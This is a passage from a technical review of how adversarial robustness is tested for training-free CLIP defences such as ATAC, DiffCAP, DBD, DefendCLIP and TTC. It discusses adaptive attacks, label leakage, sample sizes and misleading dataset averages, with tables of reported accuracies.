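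ATAC's gate computes a consistency score, which is the average cosine between each drift and the mean drift. If the score exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding by seven times the mean drift. Otherwise, it leaves the embedding unchanged. ATAC's accuracy across 13 datasets averages 80.94% under ten-step PGD on plain CLIP at 4/255, compared with 60.20% on clean images.

ATAC's accuracy was 20 points higher with an attack than without one, which suggested to Su and Balogh that it exploits the attack itself. Untargeted PGD keeps pushing the embedding away from the true class long after CLIP has misclassified the image. The direction of that push shows where the true class lies, and ATAC reverses it. They tested this explanation on six datasets with attacks that give away less about the true class, still without telling the attacker about ATAC. Average accuracy fell from 81.36% to 54.13% when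 PGD stopped at the first misclassification, to 37.51% with a label-free attack, and to 35.44% with a targeted attack. An attacker who only wants one particular wrong answer can therefore remove more than half of ATAC's protection without knowing about the defence.

The two adaptive attacks follow opposite strategies:

- Lure opens the gate on purpose. The attacker raises the consistency score and maximises the loss of the whole system, including the correction.
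- Avoid tries to keep the gate closed. The attacker lowers the score and maximises the loss of plain CLIP.

Su and Balogh used matching attacks on TTC, whose gate opens when the drift is small. The Lure version builds on the attack Xing and colleagues had suggested. All attacks had a budget of 4/255 and took ten steps of 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ATAC, PGD on CLIP | ATAC, Avoid | ATAC, Lure | TTC, PGD on CLIP | TTC, Avoid | TTC, Lure |
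|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27 | 11.25 | 5.83 | 9.06 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Caltech256 | 90.86 | 47.50 | 15.83 | 27.25 | 8.75 | 4.58 |
| OxfordPets | 87.46 | 45.83 | 10.83 | 24.64 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| StanfordCars | 70.80 | 18.33 | 4.17 | 12.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EuroSAT | 66.57 | 9.17 | 6.25 | 13.57 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| DTD (textures) | 76.06 | 15.42 | 3.33 | 11.40 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Average | 79.67 | 24.58 | 7.71 | 16.46 | 2.43 | 1.11 |

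The last row averages the six rows above it. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly, with 76.67% for ATAC under PGD and 7.21% under Lure. By either set of averages, ATAC loses about nine tenths of its measured robustness when the attack changes from PGD to Lure.

ATAC's lead over adversarial fine-tuning also nearly disappears. On the same six datasets, Su and Balogh list accuracies for PMG-AFT that average 7.59% under ten-step PGD at 4/255. ATAC's average was 72 points higher when the attacker ignored the defence, but only about a tenth of a point higher when the attacker knew it. ATAC still has much higher clean accuracy on these datasets, averaging 57.3% compared with 34.1% for PMG-AFT.

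The Lure attack reached every part of ATAC. ATAC's flips and rotations are fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to average over random choices, and gradients pass through the copies, the smooth gate and the correction. But the search took only ten steps of 1/255, just enough to cross the permitted range once, and Su and Balogh mention neither repeated runs nor values of λ other than 1. A longer search would probably lower the 7.71%.

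The weight may also partly explain why Avoid performs poorly. Lowering the consistency score from 0.95 to 0.85 adds only 0.1 to the attacker's loss, about as much as increasing the lead in cosine similarity by 0.001. Su and Balogh give another reason, which is that the two goals conflict because raising the loss makes the drifts more consistent. Their test with early stopping supports this. An attacker could ease the conflict by capping the loss, but Su and Balogh didn't try this.

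The test of TTC is less rigorous. The attack averaged the drift ratio over 40 noise samples but simulated only one counterattack step. The sign function in that step also kept the gradient from reflecting how the counterattack would change in response to the attack. The paper lists a counterattack budget of 2/255 for this test, compared with 4/255 in the PGD test, so a weaker version of TTC may account for some of the drop in accuracy. Even so, accuracy fell to about 1%, which means TTC gave little protection in this test.

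The formula printed in the ATAC paper shows how easily an adaptive test can go wrong. It moves the embedding away from the embeddings of the five copies, which would make an attacked image worse. This is probably a misprint, since the defence works against ordinary PGD. But the attack's pseudocode contains the same formula. If the attack had used it while the defence moved the embedding towards the copies, the attack would have been optimised against a different defence from the one being tested.

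### DiffCAP under BPDA and EOT

DiffCAP cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed it for systems such as LLaVA as well as for CLIP:

1. It adds a little Gaussian noise to the image and compares CLIP's embeddings before and after.
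2. It keeps adding noise until the cosine between two consecutive embeddings reaches 0.96, which suggests that the noise has drowned out the attack.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise, and the system processes the cleaned image.

The second item determines how much correction an image needs. In tests where the attacker knew only the undefended model, DiffCAP kept 80.9% zero-shot accuracy on Caltech101 and 81.1% on ImageNet-R at 4/255.

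Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP adaptively on captioning and question answering, but not on zero-shot classification. They put it in front of OpenFlamingo and LLaVA and ran APGD for 50 steps at 8/255 on 100 random images from each dataset. They used the real defence in the forward pass and BPDA with the identity in the backward pass. For the EOT version, they averaged three gradients per step. The next table gives CIDEr scores for captioning (COCO and Flickr30k) and percentage accuracy for question answering (TextVQA and VQAv2). The last column gives the undefended systems' scores on the images from the EOT attack.

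| System and dataset | Clean | APGD without the defence | BPDA | BPDA and EOT | BPDA and EOT, DiffCAP removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 29.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 | 15.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 18.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 18.0 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 | 19.5 |
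| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 18.0 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 27.1 |

DiffCAP loses little in any of these tests, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it resists adaptive attacks. There are several reasons to doubt that the attack was strong enough to show this.

The defended systems scored higher with EOT than without it in four of the eight rows, although EOT should strengthen an attack on a randomised defence. With plain BPDA, both TextVQA scores were higher than under APGD on the undefended system, so taking the defence into account seemed to weaken the attack slightly. Small samples explain some of this, since an accuracy near 67% on 100 images has a standard error of almost five points. Three gradients per step may also be too few for a defence that adds a lot of noise.

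The last column suggests a problem with the gradients. The attack targeted LLaVA with DiffCAP in place but lowered its COCO caption score by only 7.3 points. Without DiffCAP, the same images reduced the score from 125.9 to 19.5. The attack found changes that harm LLaVA, but apparently none that survive the cleaning. DiffCAP may remove all harmful changes, but the identity substitute would produce the same pattern because it contains no information about which changes the diffusion model erases.

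Fu and colleagues' attack on DiffCAP includes the stopping rule and its threshold in the forward pass but ignores them in the backward pass, although they write that it fully exploits the attacker's knowledge of both. No added term rewards the attacker for making DiffCAP stop early. For budgets above 4/255, they set a minimum amount of noise, which adjusted DiffCAP to the size of the attack and prevented it from stopping as early as its own rule might allow.

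A stronger test would compute the true gradient through the diffusion model. This seems feasible because the minimum amount of noise needs only about three denoising steps. The attacker could also use many more noise samples and add a loss term that raises the cosine similarity between consecutive embeddings, which would end the noising sooner. Until someone runs such a test, DiffCAP's scores under BPDA are weak evidence of robustness.

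### What an attack on DBD would need

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, describe a defence called DBD, short for directional bias-guided defence, that resembles ATAC. It makes 31 altered versions of the image, keeps the 16 embeddings that give the most certain predictions, and measures how consistently they differ from the original embedding:

$$S_{\text{db}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i - f_0,\;\bar d\,\big), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-f_0)$$

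Here $f_0$ is the original embedding, $f_i$ are the ones DBD keeps, and $k = 16$. If the score is above a threshold, DBD moves the original embedding along $\bar d$ by a multiple of its length. Otherwise, it uses the average of the altered embeddings, so every image receives some correction.

Liu and colleagues state a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, and justify it much as Malik and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues' main result is that accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 exceeds clean accuracy. As with ATAC, this indicates that the defence uses information left by an attacker who wasn't trying to hide it.

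An adaptive attack on DBD would need most of the available tools:

| Part of DBD | Obstacle for the attacker | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, scaling, blurring | None | Ordinary gradient |
| Random crops, Gaussian noise | Results change from run to run | EOT |
| JPEG compression, fewer colour levels | Slope is zero almost everywhere | BPDA with the identity |
| Choice of 16 embeddings | A small change can swap one for another | Smooth weights instead of a strict choice |
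| Threshold on the score | Slope is zero | Smooth gate and a term that lowers the score |

A simpler attack may also work against DBD. ATAC's accuracy more than halved under a targeted attack that did not account for the defence, and DBD relies on the same hidden direction. Testing DBD with a targeted attack on plain CLIP would take little compute and would show how much of its accuracy depends on the use of untargeted PGD.

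### What adaptive attacks cost

The compute an attack needs grows with the number of attack steps, the number of samples per gradient and the number of encoder passes in the defence. DBD uses 32 encoder passes, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 samples needs 100 × 20 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes per image and as many backward passes. An ordinary PGD-100 attack needs 100 of each. At the 3.6 milliseconds per image that Su and Balogh measured for plain CLIP, the forward passes alone would take about four minutes.

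Attacking ATAC takes little compute. The ten-step Lure attack on ATAC took 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds for TTC. Su and Balogh count the longer time as an advantage of their defence, but it would hardly stop anyone. At that rate, five runs of 100 steps would take about half a minute per image, or about nine hours for a test on 1,000 images.

DiffCAP needs about 1.1 seconds to clean an image, so an attack with 50 steps and three samples per step takes nearly three minutes per image, not counting the time LLaVA needs. With 100 samples per step, it takes about an hour and a half. A slow defence therefore hinders testers more than real attackers, because a tester may have eight sets of 100 images to attack, while an attacker may care about only one image. Testers often use fewer images, steps and samples to save time, which makes the measured accuracy higher and less reliable.

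### Why surviving an attack proves little

An adaptive attack may fail because the defence is robust, or because the attack used a poor substitute, a badly chosen λ or too short a search. In the tests of ATAC, both attacks used full knowledge of the defence, yet accuracy was 24.58% under Avoid and 7.71% under Lure. If Su and Balogh had run only Avoid, they would have reported about three times the accuracy, and readers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

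The inventors of a defence usually also build the attack used to test it, as they did for the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. They know the system best, but they have little incentive to keep looking for a stronger attack once the defence appears robust.

Some checks can expose a weak attack even when no stronger one is available for comparison. The loss of the whole defended system should rise during the search, and an adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the defence. On TextVQA, the adaptive attack on DiffCAP without EOT did less damage than the attack that ignored the defence.

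The clearest way to check an attack's strength is to give it a very large budget. At 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. ATAC uses no randomness, so it would then give every image the same label and score about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Su and Balogh measured 98.25% accuracy for ATAC at this budget, using PGD on plain CLIP. At least 88 points of that accuracy come from the attack's failure to find changes as simple as turning every image grey.

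## Which images are counted and how results are averaged

Two testers can run the same attack on the same defence and report different accuracies if they attack different images, count successes differently or average over different datasets.

### Label leakage

Plain CLIP misclassifies about a third of the test images in the 12 datasets that Malik and colleagues used, even without an attack. Some testers attack these images too, then count every image that the defended system classifies correctly. The defence's score can then include images that plain CLIP got wrong before the attack. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage.

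Suppose CLIP classifies 620 of 1,000 images correctly. The tester attacks all 1,000, and the defence happens to correct 10% of the 380 that CLIP got wrong. Those 38 images count as "robust" and add 3.8 percentage points to robust accuracy, without the defence having resisted any attack.

Defenses often correct images that CLIP misclassified before the attack, as in the tests of ATAC, because the attack reveals the true class. PGD pushes the embedding away from the true class even when CLIP's answer is already wrong. DefendCLIP and AOM use noisy copies of the image to reverse that push, which can move the embedding into the true class.

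Malik and colleagues checked this explanation by running DefendCLIP's correction on the images that CLIP had originally misclassified, with and without an attack. The correction fixed almost none of them without an attack but tens of thousands after one. At the most extreme settings, it fixed about two thirds of them.

### The DefendCLIP re-test

DefendCLIP has two main settings, the amount of noise in the copies and the distance the embedding moves. Malik and colleagues varied both while attacking every image. At the longest distance, the best accuracies were 73.5% at 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, although plain CLIP classifies only 66.5% of the unattacked images correctly. When they counted only images that CLIP had classified correctly before the attack, no setting exceeded 66.5%. Leakage can therefore also mislead developers, who will tend to choose the largest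 correction they try if they tune a defence on the inflated score.

At DefendCLIP's published settings, the effect is smaller. Leakage adds 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255.

The original results fit this estimate. In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas list DefendCLIP's accuracy at 4/255 on 15 datasets. Its average accuracy on the 12 datasets that Malik and colleagues also used is 51.1%, compared with 46.9% in the re-test. The 4.3-point gap is close to the 4.5 points attributed to leakage, though differences in code or random noise may contribute.

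A reader can often detect leakage without rerunning the experiments. If a defence scores higher under attack than plain CLIP does on clean images, the difference must come from images that plain CLIP got wrong. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, Su and Balogh report 15.25% clean accuracy for plain CLIP and 65.55% for ATAC under attack. At least 50 points of ATAC's score therefore come from images that CLIP misclassified. Leakage probably also explains AOM's suspiciously high score on the same dataset in Deng and colleagues' table.

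### What the remedy leaves out

Malik and colleagues attack only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly and pass the rest through the defence unchanged. They re-ran all the competing defences this way. This removes leakage, but the choice of images to attack still depends on what plain CLIP gets right, whereas a real attacker wants the defended system to fail.

To see the difference in the example of 1,000 images, suppose the defence restores 400 of the 620 attacked images, but the defended system gets 20 of those 400 wrong when nobody attacks them. Suppose it also corrects five of the other 380 images without an attack, and three of these five stay correct under attack.

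| Counting rule | Images counted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack all images and count every correct answer | 400 + 38 | 43.8% |
| Attack only what plain CLIP gets right | 400 + 5 | 40.5% |
| Count an image only if the defended system is right both with and without the attack | 380 + 3 | 38.3% |

Under the rule in the middle row, five images count as robust without being attacked. Another 20 count even though the attacker could fool the system by submitting them unchanged. AOM's results suggest that such images are common. In Malik and colleagues' own test, its accuracy under attack at 1/255 is five points above its clean accuracy, so the attack must have changed the prediction from wrong to right on at least 5% of the images.

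Attacking fewer images also leaves the attack itself unchanged. PGD still pushes correctly classified images away from their true class, and a defence can still reverse that push. ATAC lost more than half its accuracy when Su and Balogh used attacks that reveal less about the true class, and attacking fewer images wouldn't have shown this drop.

The choice of denominator can also make the same result look much better. The 400 restored images are 64.5% of the 620 attacked images but 40.0% of all 1,000.

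### When robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a fixed classifier's accuracy under the best attack can't exceed its clean accuracy. If measured accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the attack helped the classifier on some images. The cause may be label leakage, an attack that ignores the defence, or both.

Accuracy under attack should be compared with the clean accuracy of the same defended system. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, Brahma and Biswas report 37.86% for DefendCLIP under attack at 4/255, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 31.11%. A comparison with plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 42.59% would hide this. *Backdoor as Probe* presents BaP, a defence that edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a detectable signal. BaP also scores higher on attacked aircraft photographs (22.4%) than on clean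 ones (20.7%).

A defence that changes the classifier can score higher under attack than plain CLIP scores on clean images. TTC raises clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 42.59% to 53.24%, so if it kept 45% under the best attack, it would beat plain CLIP's clean accuracy without any counting error. Malik and colleagues call such a result impossible under correct scoring, which is too strong for a defence that also improves clean accuracy. TTC's robust accuracy on EuroSAT still can't exceed its own clean accuracy of 53.24%.

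### Randomised defences

A defence that adds random noise may classify an image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A tester can report the accuracy from one run, the average accuracy over several runs, or the share of images classified correctly in every run.

Suppose one defence always classifies the same 80% of attacked images correctly, while another has an 80% chance of success on every image. Both have an average accuracy of 80%. After ten independent runs, the share of images classified correctly every time is still 80% for the first defence but only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, for the second. Average accuracy suits cases where an attacker can submit an image only once. If a photo service lets people upload the same picture repeatedly, it is more realistic to count an image as a failure if any run misclassifies it.

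Su and Balogh report averages and standard deviations over three runs. TTE, which averages CLIP's outputs over flipped and cropped copies, scored 32.56% on STL-10 with a standard deviation of 11.76 points, so a single run would give an unreliable estimate of its average score. TTC's average over 13 datasets varied by only 0.05 points, so it is repeatable on the same images. But this doesn't show how many individual images changed from right to wrong between runs, or how TTC would do on other images.

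Defenders can reduce the randomness by averaging over a larger number of noisy copies. In Brahma and Biswas's test on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, DefendCLIP's accuracy rose from 48.49% with one noisy copy to 53.70% with 10 and 54.31% with 20.

### The worst case for each image

Papers usually report a separate accuracy for each attack, but a real attacker can try several attacks on one image and keep whichever works. *Backdoor as Probe* (BaP) reports results for seven attacks on ImageNet at 4/255, with different losses and search methods. TTC's accuracy ranges from 0.3% to 25.4% and averages 7.6%, but its accuracy against an attacker who tries all seven is at most 0.3%. BaP's accuracy ranges from 34.6% to 42.4%, so its accuracy against the same attacker is at most 34.6%.

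The combined accuracy may be much lower than the lowest separate figure. Let $c$ be the clean accuracy and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the accuracies under two attacks. If every image that survives an attack was also correct without one, the share that survives both, $a_{12}$, satisfies

$$\max(0,\; a_1+a_2-c) \;\le\; a_{12} \;\le\; \min(a_1,a_2)$$

BaP's clean accuracy is 60.3%, which falls to 34.6% under PGD with class names and 40.0% under a label-free attack. The share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks could be anywhere from 14.3% to 34.6%. Only results for individual images can narrow this range.

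The same applies to versions of one adaptive attack. *Backdoor as Probe* adds a loss term to the attack to suppress BaP's detection signal, and tries four weights for it. On ImageNet at 1/255, accuracy is 39.6% with a weight of 0, 34.0% with 0.01, 27.2% with 0.1 and 34.7% with 1. An attacker can run all four versions on every image, so BaP's robust accuracy is at most 27.2%, and probably lower.

### How many images a test needs

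Testers often run adaptive attacks on only a few hundred images. If a defence classifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole dataset is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Images | Interval for a measured 50% | Interval for a measured 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| 250 | 43.8% to 56.2% | 6.3% to 13.7% |
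| 500 | 45.6% to 54.4% | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 8.1% to 11.9% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. A sample of 100 images is enough to show that an attack reduces accuracy from 80% to 10%, but not to rank two defences whose accuracies differ by five points.

In Su and Balogh's adaptive tests, the accuracies are all multiples of 1/240 after rounding, which suggests that they attacked about 240 images per dataset. If so, ATAC's average of 7.71% under the Lure attack has an uncertainty interval of roughly 6.3% to 9.1%. The fine-tuned encoder PMG-AFT averages 7.59% on the same datasets, so we can't tell from this test which is more robust. With that many images, TTC's 0.00% on OxfordPets could reflect a true accuracy as high as about 1.2%.

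Testing two defences on the same images measures the difference between them more precisely than testing them on separate samples. Suppose both are tested on the same 1,000 images, and 60 are classified correctly only by defence A and 30 only by defence B. A leads by three points, with an interval of about 1.1 to 4.9. If each defence had its own sample of 1,000 images and scored around 40%, the interval for the same lead would be about −1.3 to 7.3.

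These intervals cover only the choice of images. A weak attack gives a misleading score on 50,000 images just as it does on 100.

### What a dataset average hides

Most papers average over datasets, which gives each dataset the same weight. In the datasets Malik and colleagues use, each of DTD's 1,880 texture images counts as much as 16 of Caltech256's 30,607 images. Weighting Brahma and Biswas's DefendCLIP results on the 12 shared datasets by these image counts would raise the average from 51.1% to 53.4%.

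An average also mixes tasks on which guessing gives very different accuracies. PCAM, the set of tissue scans, has only two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. In Brahma and Biswas's main comparison, every method's clean accuracy on PCAM is between 47% and 53%, so none of them can do the task. Some still keep much of this accuracy under attack, perhaps because they give most scans the same answer.

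Such scores can reverse a ranking. Under a CW attack at 1/255, Hedge Defense averages 15.11% over the 15 datasets and Anti-adversary 13.74%. On PCAM, Hedge Defense scores 46.92% and Anti-adversary 5.07%. Without PCAM, Anti-adversary leads with an average of 14.36% to Hedge Defense's 12.84%. At 4/255, PCAM contributes more than a quarter of TeCoA's summed scores, and excluding it lowers TeCoA's average from 11.16% to 8.80%.

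The problem also affects datasets with more than two classes. EuroSAT has ten, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 10%. TeCoA's 10.71% and PMG-AFT's 10.36% on EuroSAT at 4/255 are therefore little evidence of robustness.

Two papers that report results on the same dataset may use different images. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* tests on 2,465 images from Caltech101, 8,100 from EuroSAT and 50,000 from ImageNet. Malik and colleagues use 8,677 from Caltech101, 27,000 from EuroSAT and 5,000 from ImageNet.

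### TTC's score in different papers

TTC, which changes the pixels of suspicious images to push their embeddings away, appears as a baseline in most later papers. The table gives its average accuracy (%) at 4/255. In all of these tests, the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

| Source | Encoder | Datasets | PCAM included | Attack | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 16 | Yes | PGD-10 | 20.63 |
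| Brahma and Biswas | ViT-B/32 | 15 | Yes | PGD-10 | 21.45 |
| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | 13 | No | PGD-10 | 19.74 |
| *When CLIP Sees More*, earlier results | ViT-B/32 | 5 | No | PGD-10 | 23.93 |
| Malik and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 12 | No | PGD-10 | 23.31 |
| Malik and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 9 | No | PGD-100 | 31.33 |
| *When CLIP Sees More*, own test | ViT-B/32 | 10 | No | PGD-100 | 6.8 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | ViT-B/16 | 16 | Yes | PGD | 8.5 |

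The last figure combines the paper's averages for four groups of datasets, weighted by the number of datasets in each.

The top four rows appear to come from a single set of measurements, since their figures match to the decimal on every dataset the papers share. The choice of datasets alone moves the average from 19.74% to 23.93%. Malik and colleagues reran TTC on 12 datasets and got an average about two points higher than the 21.2% given by the original figures for those datasets.

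The gap between 31.33% and 6.8% is much harder to explain, because both tests used 100-step PGD on the same encoder. The nine datasets behind the higher score include CIFAR-10 and STL-10, on which TTC does relatively well, while the ten behind the lower score include neither. In the original ten-step results, TTC averages 21.7% on the nine datasets and 16.7% on the ten, excluding UCF101, which those results don't cover. The difference in datasets therefore explains perhaps five of the 24.5 points.

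TTC's settings probably account for more of the difference. Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps at 4/255 instead of their usual two. Malik and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 62.57% for TTC. On the same datasets, the original five-step version averages 62.5% and the two-step version 65.5%. *When CLIP Sees More* tested TTC with its default settings and found that it lowered clean accuracy by only 2.3 points, which suggests fewer steps and a weaker correction. The attack's step size may also have differed.

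Results also depend on the encoder. *Backdoor as Probe* tested TTC on three encoders at 1/255, and its average over 16 datasets was 24.5% with ViT-B/16, 28.8% with ViT-L/14 and 31.0% with ViT-B/32. Xing and colleagues reported 39.17% with ViT-B/32, so the encoder explains less than half of the gap between the two papers' main results. A larger encoder can help one defence and hurt another. In *When CLIP Sees More*, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raises MAC's accuracy at 4/255 from 45.2% to 64.3% but lowers TTC's from 6.8% to 4.6%.
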